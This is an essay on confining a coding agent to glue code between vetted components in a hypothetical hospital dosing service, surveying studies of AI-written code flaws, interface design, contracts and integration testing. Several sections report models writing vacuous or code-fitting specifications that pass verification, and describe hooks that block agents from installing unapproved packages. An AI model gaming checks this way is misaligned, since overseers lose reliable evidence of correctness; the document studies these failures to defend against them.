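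Google has gone furthest with this approach. In *Safe Coding*, Kern (2025) argues that many vulnerabilities arise when a developer uses a common programming operation that is safe only under certain conditions and breaks one of them without noticing. These conditions depend on code elsewhere in the program. Training developers and looking for bugs afterwards hasn't reduced these vulnerabilities enough, so Kern wants languages, libraries and frameworks, rather than developers, to ensure that the conditions hold. According to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, Google has done this across hundreds of applications and brought some common classes of defect close to zero.

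Google (2024) also reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in six years, as developers wrote more new code in safer languages. Google says the number of these vulnerabilities is falling too, which is stronger evidence than the percentages alone. All of this evidence is Google's account of its own methods. Few hospitals could build anything similar, but they can use frameworks that others have built on the same principle.

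Ong and Vikati's results show how much a framework can help an agent. They gave agents identical instructions for two frameworks and tested 25 stated requirements. The agents passed 92–96% of the tests with FastAPI, which checks incoming data and handles several other security tasks automatically, with the same score in every run. They averaged 73–75% with Next.js, which leaves more of this to the programmer, and individual runs ranged from 56% to 92%.

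About half of the gap came from six tests that FastAPI's built-in features made easier. The agents also wrote worse connecting code without those features. For example, Claude Code's upload page accepted programs in two of three Next.js runs, although the instructions allowed only two types of data file. The two frameworks differ in other ways, including their programming language. The authors' company also offers this kind of analysis to software makers. Still, the same agents did noticeably better when a component handled more of the task.

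Rewriting old components can also bring back old flaws. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a project in which agents rewrote 24 widely used C libraries in Rust, which prevents most memory errors. The researchers told the agents which past vulnerabilities of other kinds to avoid, but a single search by an AI agent still found several of them in each library, on average. The rewritten libraries are safer from memory errors, but they lack some of the protections the original developers had added over years of bug reports.

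Code written from scratch also has parts that can fail to connect. In *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), AI models wrote replacements for outside Python libraries. When the researchers ran tests that people had written for the original libraries, 33 of 40 modules didn't provide the names that the tests tried to import. The specifications hadn't fixed those names, so a module could meet its specification and still fail to connect. An unrestricted agent that writes both sides of a connection can make the names match, but it can also get both sides wrong in the same way.

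### Flaws that remain in the connections

Tenzai's other results are less encouraging. All five agents introduced a flaw that let an attacker make the server send requests to any address. Four of the five allowed orders with negative quantities when the instructions didn't say that quantities had to be positive. The agents handled simple access rules reasonably well but struggled with more complicated ones, even when the instructions explained them in detail.

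A framework can prevent SQL injection because the right behaviour is the same for every application. Rules about which addresses a server should contact, or which nurse may order which drug, depend on the application, so a framework can't supply them, and an agent restricted to glue code would still have to write or configure them. Tenzai, which sells security testing, found the flaws with its own product, though according to the talk abstract, people checked each one.

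Protective code also does nothing if the program never calls it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test in which three agents built two applications one feature at a time. DryRun Security, which sells code-review tools and used them for the test, found 143 security issues in 30 sets of changes. Every agent wrote code to limit repeated requests, such as attempts to guess a password, but none connected it to the application. In the game they built, all three agents wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests but did not apply it to WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so both sides can send messages.

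Replacing the agents' login check with a vetted one wouldn't have fixed this, because the agents' check already worked. Someone who reviewed only the component list would see a login check and a request limiter, and could reasonably assume the game used both.

The most serious field case involves Lovable, a service that builds websites from written descriptions. Many of its sites store their data with Supabase, a separate database service that supports the same kind of access rules the hospital relies on. Any visitor can see the database's address and a public key, which is safe only if the database has rules saying which rows each person may read or change.

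Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* describes a scan of 1,645 Lovable projects in March 2025. In 170 of them, about 10%, missing or inadequate access rules exposed 303 endpoints (addresses where a program can request data). Some revealed names, phone numbers or payment details. On one site, Palmer could add a record marked "paid" without going through Stripe, the payment company. Nothing in Palmer's account suggests that Supabase or Stripe malfunctioned. The site had connected them in a way that let a visitor bypass both the access rules and the payment.

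Palmer works for Replit, which competes with Lovable. The scan covered only home pages on a list of featured projects, so 10% isn't a reliable estimate for all Lovable sites. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates the flaw as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) records that Lovable disputes the vulnerability on the grounds that each customer has accepted responsibility for protecting their application's data. Many customers had probably never heard of row-level access rules, so in practice no one took responsibility for meeting the condition.

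Lovable has since improved its default settings, but Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* reports that wrong or incomplete access rules are still the most common vulnerability in Pluto's scans of projects made with AI website builders. Pluto sells security services, but its finding is plausible because developers can override a safe default when it gets in their way.

Strict separation between components doesn't ensure that they handle each other's data safely. Chrome separates the parts of a browser extension, gives them different privileges, and makes them communicate through fixed channels. *When AI Takes the Wheel* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines extensions that nine models wrote from 140 descriptions. Depending on the model, 18–50% of the extensions were vulnerable, often because a privileged part acted on data from an untrusted web page without checking it. These rates are weak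 evidence about ordinary extensions written by current models, because the models tested are old, the descriptions came from extensions with known vulnerabilities, and the researchers looked for dangerous data flows without trying to exploit them.

### Secure features in existing projects

An agent that writes glue code has to work with code it didn't write and may understand poorly. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested agents on this kind of work with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from real open-source projects. Each task is based on a feature that human programmers had once written with a vulnerability and later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again, without telling it about the vulnerability. They then tested separately whether the feature worked and whether it was secure.

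The agent that produced the most working features used Claude 4 Sonnet. It succeeded on 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure.

One task was to write a password-checking function for Django, a web framework. If an account has no usable password, the secure version still does about as much work as a real check. The agent's version immediately returned "no", which was correct, but an attacker who measured the response time could learn which usernames exist. The rest of Django relies on the function being slow, a requirement most people wouldn't think to put in a contract.

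Naming the vulnerability for the agent raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure from 11.8% to only 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the likely vulnerabilities itself, the share rose to 14.5%, but fewer of its features worked.

Newer models do better but still leave many flaws. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports tests of four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on SusVibes and a benchmark of short pieces of code. The models solved 83–95% of the tasks, and 24–36% of their answers were both working and secure. Making a model list possible attacks first and review its code afterwards raised this to 47–56%, but took four to five times as much computing. In several cases, a model's notes included the right defence but its code did not. Checkmarx, which sells application security, paid for the study and says it didn't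 influence the tests or conclusions.

Agents probably make mistakes less often in ordinary work than either set of figures suggests, because the tasks are ones where people or earlier models tended to go wrong. The figures also don't show whether glue code has closer to 20 or 53 defects per thousand lines. The average reference solution in SusVibes is 175 lines long, and 79.3% of Claude 4 Sonnet's working solutions were insecure. If those solutions were about as long as the reference solutions, they had at least 4.5 security defects per thousand lines. This estimate includes only the flaw each task tested for, in code chosen because it was risky, so the overall defect density could be much higher or lower.

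### Accidents without defects

Fewer defects might not mean fewer accidents. In the 2020 column *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, Leveson argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including its equipment and operators, and that software can't be safe or unsafe by itself. Accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification, because the parts can interact in ways nobody planned for. A common cause is that the software's model of the world is out of date.

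Suppose a doctor in the hospital's emergency department injects a drug by hand and enters it in the record an hour later. In the meantime, the patient moves to a ward, where a nurse orders the same drug through the new service. The database correctly shows no earlier dose, the calculator returns the right amount, and the pump delivers it, so the patient gets the drug twice. No line of code broke its specification, so both versions would have zero defects by the worked example's count.

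The blogger egdaylight quotes Leveson's claims that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements" and that formal verification can only show that two formal models are consistent. If this is right, cutting defects from 65 to 25.8 could leave the number of accidents almost unchanged. The first claim is probably too strong for AI-written web applications, where missing access rules have exposed people's data though no requirement called for it. It fits a medical system better, especially one where auditors have already removed most ordinary coding errors.

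Leveson also rejects probability estimates of this kind of risk, because they assume that parts fail independently, and software connects parts in ways that break this assumption. This is a fair criticism of using the worked example as a forecast, but the example can still show what would have to be true for the restriction to fail.

Leveson's argument shows that four good audits can't establish that the service is safe, because none of the auditors knew that doctors sometimes inject drugs by hand. The argument isn't a reason to let the agent write everything, since an unrestricted version of the service would give the same patient the same second dose and would also have more coding errors.

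### What could make the glue worse

The restriction could raise the number of glue defects, not just their share, in several ways. The most obvious is by creating more connections. In the worked example, glue with 20 defects per thousand lines could grow to 3,160 lines before the restricted version had as many defects as the unrestricted one. Suppose the 1,200 lines connect every pair among four components, with about 200 lines for each of the six pairs. Connecting every pair among six components would then take 3,000 lines, just within the limit. Seven components would take 4,200, bringing the total to about 86 defects. Most systems don't connect every pair, but splitting the components into small pieces could still cancel much of the benefit.

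An agent may also lack information that it would have had if it had written the component itself. For example, an agent writing a dose calculator has to decide whether it takes kilograms. If the agent is given a finished calculator instead, it depends on the documentation for the unit and may guess if the unit isn't there.

Supplying the missing information can help. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that telling Claude Opus 4.5 which weaknesses to avoid raised the share of its code that was both correct and secure from 56% to 69%. Similar hints helped much less in SusVibes, perhaps because the agents there had to fit their code into large existing projects. Even where hints help, a hospital can include only the requirements it knows about.

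Reviewers may be less careful when they hear that the components are vetted. Researchers don't seem to have tested this, but there is related evidence. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Iha et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet believed that their code was more secure. Lovable's security scanner could also have falsely reassured customers. The company added it after Palmer reported the missing access rules, but it checked only whether a project had any rules, and Palmer complained that this gave "a false sense of security".

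Reviewers would have to become much less careful to cancel the benefit in the worked example. If they find 80% of the 65 defects in the unrestricted version, 13 remain. In the restricted version, they need to find only half of the 25.8 defects to leave about the same number, and they have 1,200 new lines to read instead of 10,000. But if they skip the glue code because it looks routine, they leave almost twice as many defects as careful reviewers of the unrestricted version would.

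Models also tend to repeat the same mistakes. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports that when seven older models completed code where programmers had once made errors, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models often choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

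This makes a second model less useful as a reviewer, though it doesn't by itself mean more defects. Suppose the second model misses 30% of defects. If its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it misses about seven of the 24 glue defects. If half of the 24 come from misunderstandings that both models share, it misses all 12 of those and 30% of the other 12, or about 16 in total. A different model can still help, as one did when it found the unrealistic assumptions in Ebner's proofs, but its approval is weaker evidence than it looks.

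### The hospital's estimate

An unrestricted agent would probably have chosen an existing database and login service for the hospital anyway. The restriction mainly stops it from writing its own dose calculator and pump gateway, and from changing the database's access rules. That work could easily exceed 830 lines, and mistakes in it could hurt patients, so the restriction probably lowers the total risk. The size of the reduction depends on whether the glue code handles weights, permissions and repeated orders correctly.

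The approver can test the most important assumption in the estimate by having someone closely read a sample of the glue. A 300-line sample should contain about six defects if the rate is 20 per thousand lines, and about 16 if it is 53. A careful reader will miss some, so even ten confirmed defects would be a bad sign. If most of them are the same mistake, such as a missing unit conversion, the hospital should consider changing the interface so that the agent can't make it again.

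## Designing interfaces that reject wrong connections

If the agent keeps making the same mistake in the glue code, changing the interface can be more reliable than correcting each case. ACM Queue's *API Design Matters* (2007) points out that people write an interface once but call it many times, so a small design flaw causes trouble at every call. A good change to the interface likewise helps at every call.

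The hospital can't alter the dose calculator, because the proof covers only the code that the auditors examined. People can put a wrapper in front of it, a short piece of code that the agent must call instead of the calculator. The wrapper passes on only well-formed requests. Somebody has to audit the wrapper too, but it might be only 30 lines long.

*Rusty Russell's "Hard to Misuse" rules* rank interfaces by how hard they are to misuse. The best kind is impossible to get wrong, and the second-best is one where the compiler rejects a mistake. An interface that fails at run time is sixth, and one that people can use correctly only after reading the documentation is eighth. The calculator takes a weight as a plain number, so it ranks eighth at best.

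Catching a mistake at compile time also helps a coding agent, which can fix what the compiler reports. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) reports that giving models a compiler reduced faulty solutions from 948 to 334. Errors involving undefined names fell by 86.8%.

This section describes five kinds of design, roughly from strongest to weakest. The first two stop a mistake before the program runs, and the fifth stops it only when a patient's order is already on its way.

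### Units that the compiler checks

A unit type attaches a unit to a number. If the calculator's wrapper accepts only kilograms and the database reader returns pounds, the program won't compile until somebody adds a conversion.

*A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) sets out rules for a small language in which adding metres to feet is an error, even though both are lengths. The programmer must write every conversion explicitly, and the language takes the conversion factor from a list of declarations. Allen's language is a research project, but F# and several libraries offer unit types for everyday use.

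Unit mistakes are fairly common in scientific and engineering software. Allen cites a 2017 study that found inconsistent units in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems. A later check of a weather model found an equation that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶.

Unit types don't catch a wrong conversion factor by themselves. Suppose someone declares that a pound is 0.54 kilograms instead of about 0.454. A 154-pound patient would then get 166 milligrams of the invented drug instead of 140. Allen's checker can find this mistake only if another declaration contradicts it. If the list also defines a pound as 16 ounces and an ounce as 0.02835 kilograms, a pound must be 0.4536 kilograms, so the checker rejects the list. The check is exact, so it would also reject the rounded value 0.454.

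A wrong label is harder to catch. The database stores plain numbers, and someone has to write the line of code that labels them as pounds. If the agent labels them as kilograms, the code still compiles. The database administrator should therefore confirm that line, and the wrapper should contain it so the agent can't change it.

It also helps to do each conversion in only one place. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a system in which a model reads values from published graphs and a registry converts them to a standard form. One graph showed the square of the quantity that the registry needed. Sometimes the model and the registry both took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Either mistake made the result wrong by a factor of about 100 million. The model now has to return the values as plotted, and the registry does every conversion.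 The developers also check the values against the label, because the model can still convert them before returning them.

Unit types can't stop people from entering the wrong number. If a nurse types a patient's weight in pounds, such as 154, into a field marked "kg", the program can't detect the mistake. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority reviewed 1,291 reports of errors with patients' weights from 2008 to 2015, and 300 of them involved confusion between pounds and kilograms. It recommends recording weights only in metric units, and NCC MERP, a US council on medication errors, recommends that computer screens and infusion pumps prompt for weights only in those units.

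The main drawback is that the glue has to be in a language with strict types, and everything that handles a weight has to use them. Enyedi recommends typed languages for AI-written code, but field evidence of the benefit is limited. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) compares one company's code in Python, which doesn't check types before running, and TypeScript, which does. In one period, 48.4% of Python commits were fixes, compared with 41.7% of TypeScript commits. In a later period, 86.8% and 63.3% were. Neither difference is statistically significant by itself, and developers may use the two languages for different work.

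### Missing values that the glue can't ignore

The database uses −1 for a missing weight, so a program can use it in arithmetic as if it were a real weight. *Type-Driven API Design in Rust* recommends converting uncertain input once, where it enters the program, into Rust's Option type, which contains either a valid value or nothing. The compiler then rejects code that passes a possibly empty weight to the calculator without first handling the empty case.

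The same type could include the weighing date, and the wrapper could reject weights that are too old. That would catch the misspelled filter that returned a child's first recorded weight, which passed every other check on the list.

This design requires extra code, because the glue needs a branch for every missing value, and someone has to review what each branch does. An agent could replace a missing weight with a "typical" 70 kilograms, and the code would still compile. The code that reads the database can also miss a new way of recording a missing weight, such as 0 instead of −1. It is safer for this code to accept only weights from 0.5 to 300 kilograms and treat everything else as an error.

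### Defaults and permissions

Types help less when the glue code leaves out a whole step, such as checking who may prescribe a drug. What happens then depends on the default. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 advice that "the default situation is lack of access".

The hospital's gateway, by contrast, accepts every order from the service. A wrapper could refuse an order unless it comes with evidence that the person placing it is allowed to prescribe the drug. If the agent leaves out the check, the first test order fails and somebody notices. But legitimate orders also fail until staff have set up the permissions for every ward and drug.

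A safe default doesn't stop someone from choosing a dangerous setting, as when Amazon's developers overrode libcurl's secure default. The wrapper should therefore leave out any option that turns off a protection.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wrote that every program should have only the privileges it needs. If the glue has an unrestricted database account, one forgotten check exposes every patient's record. The hospital can instead give that account no access to records and have each query include the nurse's login, which the database verifies itself. If the glue leaves the login out, the query returns nothing. An expired login also fails, even if the agent chose a function that doesn't check the expiry date.

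This design works only if every component along the way can pass on the login or verify it, and if the database has the right access rules, which many of the Lovable sites lacked. Jobs that run overnight, when no nurse is logged in, need their own accounts with narrow permissions. And if a nurse is allowed to see two patients, the glue code can still open the wrong patient's record.

### Order numbers that make a retry harmless

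If every order has a unique number, the gateway can recognise a repeated request. It delivers the drug once and repeats its first reply to any later request that has the same number. The wrapper should require the number, because the agent could leave out an optional one.

The service should create the number when the nurse opens the order form, so that a second attempt after an error message carries the same number and the patient gets one dose. If the glue code creates it on sending, the second attempt gets a new number and the patient could get a second dose. The gateway should also refuse a request that reuses a number with a different drug or dose. Otherwise, a nurse who corrects the dose and sends the form again would get a confirmation of the old order.

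The gateway has to store the numbers for at least as long as a request might be repeated, and keep them through a restart. They don't help if the nurse closes the form and opens a new one, or if a doctor has already injected the drug by hand. For those cases, the service could warn about a recent dose of the same drug, but only if someone has recorded that dose.

### Checks while the service runs

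The wrapper should check every condition it can because nobody has vetted the glue code that calls it. This departs from Meyer's advice against repeating the caller's checks. A range check rejects −1, 0 and 1,540, but it accepts 154 even when that is the wrong value.

Comparing a number with other information catches more mistakes. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports* describes a hospital that replaced all its scales with metric-only ones after an error seriously harmed a patient. Errors continued, partly because staff still made mistakes converting between pounds and kilograms. The hospital then added two alerts, for an extreme body mass index and for a weight very different from earlier ones.

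The second alert might not catch a mistake in the glue. Suppose a patient is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 70 kilograms, a body mass index of 23. If the glue doesn't convert the weight from pounds, it is treated as 154 kilograms and the index becomes 50, which would probably trigger the first alert. The patient's earlier weights come from the same database and are in pounds too, so there would be no sudden change to trigger the second.

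A draft position statement from the Emergency Nurses Association (2025) warns that many systems give no alert when a weight entered in pounds would also be plausible in kilograms. Stricter limits would catch more of these errors but also stop more correct orders, and delaying a drug can also harm a patient. Someone has to decide who gets the alert and whether they can override it.

### Contracts that fit together

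The designs so far each protect a single connection. Written contracts can also show, before any code exists, whether several modules will fit together. *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents SYSSPEC, a method for having models write a file system, the software that organises files on a computer.

Each SYSSPEC module has a rely clause, which lists what it assumes about other modules, and a guarantee clause, which lists what it provides. Modules fit together if each module's rely clause follows from the guarantees of the modules it uses. To include an outside library, people write down its guarantees, and the model calls the library instead of writing a replacement. The hospital could treat its vetted components the same way.

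One SYSSPEC module adds a new file to a directory. It has to lock the directory while working, so that no other operation changes it at the same time. The module uses a search function with these rules:

- The starting directory must be locked before the search.
- If the search succeeds, only the directory it found is locked.
- If the search fails, nothing is locked.

The module must start and finish with nothing locked, so the code has to lock the top directory before searching and unlock the directory it found after adding the file. If the search fails, there is nothing to unlock. A model could not reliably infer these rules from the search function's name and inputs alone.

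The researchers divided a file system into 45 modules and tested how much each part of the specification helped DeepSeek-V3.1 write them.

| What the model had | Correct, of 40 modules without locking | Correct, of 5 modules with locking |
|---|---|---|
| A description of what each function does | 12 | 0 |
| The same, plus rely and guarantee clauses | 40 | 0 |
| The same, plus separate locking rules | 40 | 4 |
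| The same, plus automatic checking and retries | 40 | 5 |

The paper also gives the first result as 40%, which doesn't match 12 out of 40. The clauses made a large difference by either figure, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of the earlier failures to mismatched interfaces. Gemini 2.5 Pro also got every module right with the full method, compared with 81.8% with an ordinary prompt that included the other modules' actual code. Clear contracts may help more than access to the source code, although SYSSPEC also gave the model other help.

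The results probably show the method at its best. The researchers wrote the specifications themselves, basing the design on a file system that already had a proof and reusing some of its conditions. They judged a module correct if it passed the tests and matched their own version on inspection. The finished file system failed 64 of 754 tests in a standard suite, which they attributed to features they hadn't implemented. Nobody has proved the generated code correct, and it doesn't handle crash recovery.

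In the hospital, the calculator guarantees a dose in milligrams, and the gateway relies on a volume in millilitres. Converting one to the other requires the drug's concentration, which no component guarantees. Writing out the clauses would expose this gap before the agent could guess a concentration.

### Freezing contracts before the code exists

When AI models rewrote Python libraries for *Stdlib or Third-Party?*, 33 of 40 modules failed to match human-written tests because most contracts didn't specify the names to import. The paper calls this a "metadata omission" rather than a fault in the modules' behaviour, but a program that has to import the module can fail either way.

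Modules with tighter contracts did much better. A replacement for a library that reads YAML files, which have a published standard, passed all 67 human-written tests. A file-locking module passed none of its 13 tests because its contract allowed a different design.

The project ran into six recurring problems, including ambiguous contracts and corrections that nobody checked. The developers considered the most important fix to be freezing each contract before a model wrote any code. If the model then found a problem with the contract, a person decided what to do. A separate session wrote tests from the contract without seeing the code, so that the tests wouldn't repeat the code's mistakes. Adding details to a contract, such as how to report errors, improved compatibility more than switching to a stronger model. The developers drew these conclusions from their own project and didn't run a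 controlled experiment.

Freezing the contracts also changed the reviews. Reviewers had been suggesting changes in behaviour that nobody had asked for, and some of these made the modules less compatible with the originals. When each finding had to refer to a clause in the contract, the number of findings fell from 19–34 per module to 4–5, and the loss of compatibility stopped. Fewer findings aren't necessarily better, because reviewers could still report problems with the contract itself but reported none in these trial runs. The contracts may have been good, or the reviewers may have stopped questioning them, so somebody should review a contract before freezing it.

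### Holding the agent to approved components

None of these designs helps if the agent bypasses the wrapper or installs a different library. Hooks can prevent some of this. A hook is a small program that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work, such as just before the agent writes a file, and can block the action.

*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) uses hooks to stop agents from choosing outdated packages. When an agent tries to add a package to a project's list of dependencies, YUL looks it up in the public registry. If the version is out of date or the package doesn't exist, YUL blocks the change and returns instructions for fixing it. When the agent tries again, YUL checks the new attempt. It also checks installation commands that specify a version.

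The researchers gave two agents 60 programming tasks, running each task three times with YUL and three times without. They counted only the runs in which the agent added the expected package.

| Agent | Outdated version without YUL | Outdated first attempts that ended on the latest version with YUL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 42 of 146 runs (29%) | 39 of 42 (93%) |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54 of 139 runs (39%) | 52 of 54 (96%) |

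YUL missed two outdated packages because the agent had declared them in a part of the file that YUL didn't read. In two other runs, DeepSeek treated YUL's message as a possible attack because the suggested versions were newer than its training data. Claude Code instructs its model to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user, and Opus never treated one as a possible attack. A team that uses hooks should explain them to the agent in advance.

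YUL requires the latest release, which the auditors may never have seen, so the hospital would need a different rule for vetted components. Its hook should accept only the audited version of each approved package and name that version when it blocks another. It should also require an exact version, because a range such as "2.0 or later" could install something newer. Until people audit a security fix and update the list, the hook keeps the agent on the flawed version.

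*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists similar hooks in OpenHands, Codex and GitHub Copilot, so the approach doesn't depend on one product. But a hook that checks the dependency list won't detect an agent copying a library's code into the glue code or writing its own version of the gateway. Detecting either requires checking the code itself.

### Empty and mistaken contracts

The main objection to relying on contracts is that a model may write them badly. A model that writes both the code and the contract can satisfy the verifier with a contract that guarantees very little. *VerusEval* (2026) notes that code can pass verification even when its contract leaves out a requirement, excludes valid inputs or guarantees nothing.

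In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often programs that passed verification had a real specification. They repeated another team's method, having Claude Opus 4.7 solve programming problems in Dafny. They then checked whether each accepted program had a postcondition, a statement of what its result must satisfy, and whether any postcondition referred to a named definition in the specification.

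| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a postcondition tied to a named definition | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For about nine in ten accepted programs, the verifier checked properties such as whether the program would finish, but not whether its answer was right in general.

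The researchers caution that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a named definition, so the last row doesn't show that the other programs had worthless contracts. They also note that the example in the original team's prompt had no postcondition, and the model may have copied it, and that all the main results come from one family of models.

A named definition isn't enough either. In one of the paper's examples, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its definition of a correct answer accepts any number that isn't negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, the function can return 0 and still pass.

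Vempaty and colleagues' system delivers a program as verified only if every part is tied to a named definition. Even so, 124 of 1,080 such programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. The researchers caution that weak specifications are only one possible cause. Some failures could also come from mistakes in the tests or in translating the programs from Dafny to Rust.

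Seeing faulty code can also lead a model to write a bad contract. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models 903 faulty programs, each with a correct description of the task, and asked for a contract. They could confirm that the contract matched the description for only about a quarter of the programs. With GPT-5.5, 33 faulty programs passed verification. In 27 of them the contract described what the faulty code did, and in six it was too weak to expose the fault. An automatic method classified the contracts and agreed only moderately with human judgement, but the pattern was the same for all three models.

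This is a good reason to write contracts before the code. However, models that saw only the description and the function's inputs and outputs wrote contracts that were harder to verify. For correct programs, 9.3% of those contracts led to a complete proof, compared with 22.7% when the model saw only the code. Wang and colleagues explain that a proof also needs details of the program's internals, such as how its loops work. The hospital can first freeze what each function requires and guarantees, then let the agent add the internal details.

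### Who should write and freeze them

People make mistakes in contracts too. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had experts write specifications for 164 small programming tasks, which took several person-weeks. The best automatic check could confirm only 50 against all the examples of correct behaviour. The other 114 may still be correct, since the check often fails on correct specifications, but the researchers warn that experts can overlook subtle errors.

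So the hospital shouldn't rely on one author, human or machine. The person who knows the relevant fact should write the requirement in plain English. For example, the chief pharmacist decides which drug concentrations the service may use, and the database administrator states the unit of the stored weights. A model can turn these statements into formal contracts, but only before the glue code is written and in a separate session from the coding agent.

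The owner of each requirement then has to check that the formal version means the same thing, which is difficult for a pharmacist who can't read Dafny. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) has one model translate the contract back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another compare the translation with the requirement. The pharmacist could also read the translation. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a method that needs less human review. A model writes the contract separately in two very different formal languages, and a solver checks that the two versions are equivalent, though both could contain the same misunderstanding.

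The contracts should be few enough for people to read them all. *Intent Formalization* (2026) suggests that one well-chosen rule about a whole class of objects can replace hundreds of contracts for individual functions. For the hospital, the rule might be that no order number leads to more than one delivery. The paper also reports that model-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects, so they are useful but can't be the only safeguard.

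Once the owners agree, the approver should freeze the contracts and store them where the agent can read but not change them. The vetted components also need to be read-only while a model drafts a contract. *Spec-Harness* (2026) warns that existing tools don't check whether a model has changed the code to fit the contract it wrote. If the agent later finds that a contract omits a new drug's concentration, it should stop and ask the pharmacist.

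## Testing the connections

Suppose the hospital's agent has written the glue code to follow the frozen contracts, along with 300 tests that all pass. The approver still knows little about the connections, because many of those tests may not run two real components together.

### What a stand-in hides

A unit test checks one piece of code by itself. If that code calls a database or a pump gateway, the test usually replaces it with a stand-in, which programmers often call a mock. The mock gives a fixed answer, so the test is fast and has the same result every time. But that answer is only what the test's author expected the real component to give. If the agent writes both the code and the mock on the mistaken assumption that the gateway takes milligrams, the test will still pass.

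*LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a library that writes XML files. The real writer stops with an error if a program doesn't set an element's name before it starts writing the element. A mock of the writer accepts the calls in any order, so the unit test passes even though the program can't work.

An application can pass many tests and still have many bugs. In *All Green, Still Broken*, Bilal and Mughal (2026) describe a rental-search website they developed. In six weeks its test suite grew to 1,553 tests, all of which had to pass before each release. Over the same period they made 252 bug fixes, and six defects reached users. They assigned 110 of the fixes (44%) to four kinds of boundary that unit tests don't cover.

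| Boundary | Fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct parts that have to work together when someone uses the site | 35 | Buttons for choosing a budget did nothing |
| Server and browser | 29 | The server replied to the search box in a form that the browser code didn't expect, so the page never updated |
| Original market and a second country | 23 | A check rejected a value that was valid in the second country |
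| One part and a rule for the whole system | 23 | The site deliberately collected more listings, and a monitor reported a fault because it expected the old number |

A quoting error that broke a step in a form shipped twice. The step failed only in a running browser, and the tests for the first fix never started one, so they passed again when the error came back.

The 44% comes from a study of one application by its own developers. They sorted the fixes automatically, using keywords in the messages that programmers write with each change. They call the figure a lower bound because fixes without a matching keyword went into a general group. But a message can contain a keyword by chance, so the true figure could be lower. The four boundaries also cover more than connections between components. The faults in the second country, for example, came from a configuration that nobody had tried. Only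 the first two rows clearly involve separate parts that failed to work together, and they account for 64 fixes, or about 25%.

Coding agents may rely on mocks more than people do. Hora and Robbes (2026) examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26% of non-agent commits. They searched for words such as "mock" and "stub" and didn't measure whether the tests were worse. A mock is often the right choice, but the approver should know which side of the connection was real in each of the agent's tests.

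### Running both sides

An integration test uses the real components. The hospital would need the calculator, the gateway, a pump with no patient attached, and its database filled with invented patients. A tester enters an order as a nurse would, then measures what comes out of the pump. The measurement matters because the glue code could record an order as "confirmed" regardless of what the pump did.

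Integration tests are most useful where a wrong value, such as a weight in pounds, would look normal. They are slow to set up, and a failure doesn't immediately show which part is at fault. A quicker version tests only one connection. Someone stores a weight through the ward's own screen and reads it back through the glue code. The test that exposed the discrepancies between Spark and Hive worked in much the same way.

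Contract tests help when the two sides can't easily run together, for example because the gateway's supplier develops new versions elsewhere. They work as follows:

1. The hospital writes down examples of the requests that the glue code sends and the replies it relies on.
2. The supplier agrees to the examples.
3. The hospital tests the glue code against a mock that gives exactly those replies.
4. Before each release, the supplier sends the same requests to the real gateway and compares its replies with the examples.

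If a new version of the gateway behaves differently, the supplier's contract test fails before the hospital installs it, provided somebody thought to include an example that covers the change. One example might send order 5001, for 14 millilitres, twice and require the gateway to record a single delivery. The examples should also state units, or both sides could agree on the number 14 and mean different amounts.

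An interoperability test connects a program to one that other people wrote from the same standard. Such a test caught the swapped values in secunet's SSH module. These tests work well for published protocols and file formats. If the pumps use a standard message format, the hospital could send the glue code's messages to another manufacturer's gateway. If the test fails, someone still has to read the standard to find out which program is wrong.

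### Making components fail on purpose

Components rarely fail during an ordinary test, so much of the code that handles errors never runs. Fault injection deliberately makes them fail. The simplest way is to place a small program between the glue code and the gateway to delay, drop or repeat messages. This would expose a missing import in the code that handles a timeout.

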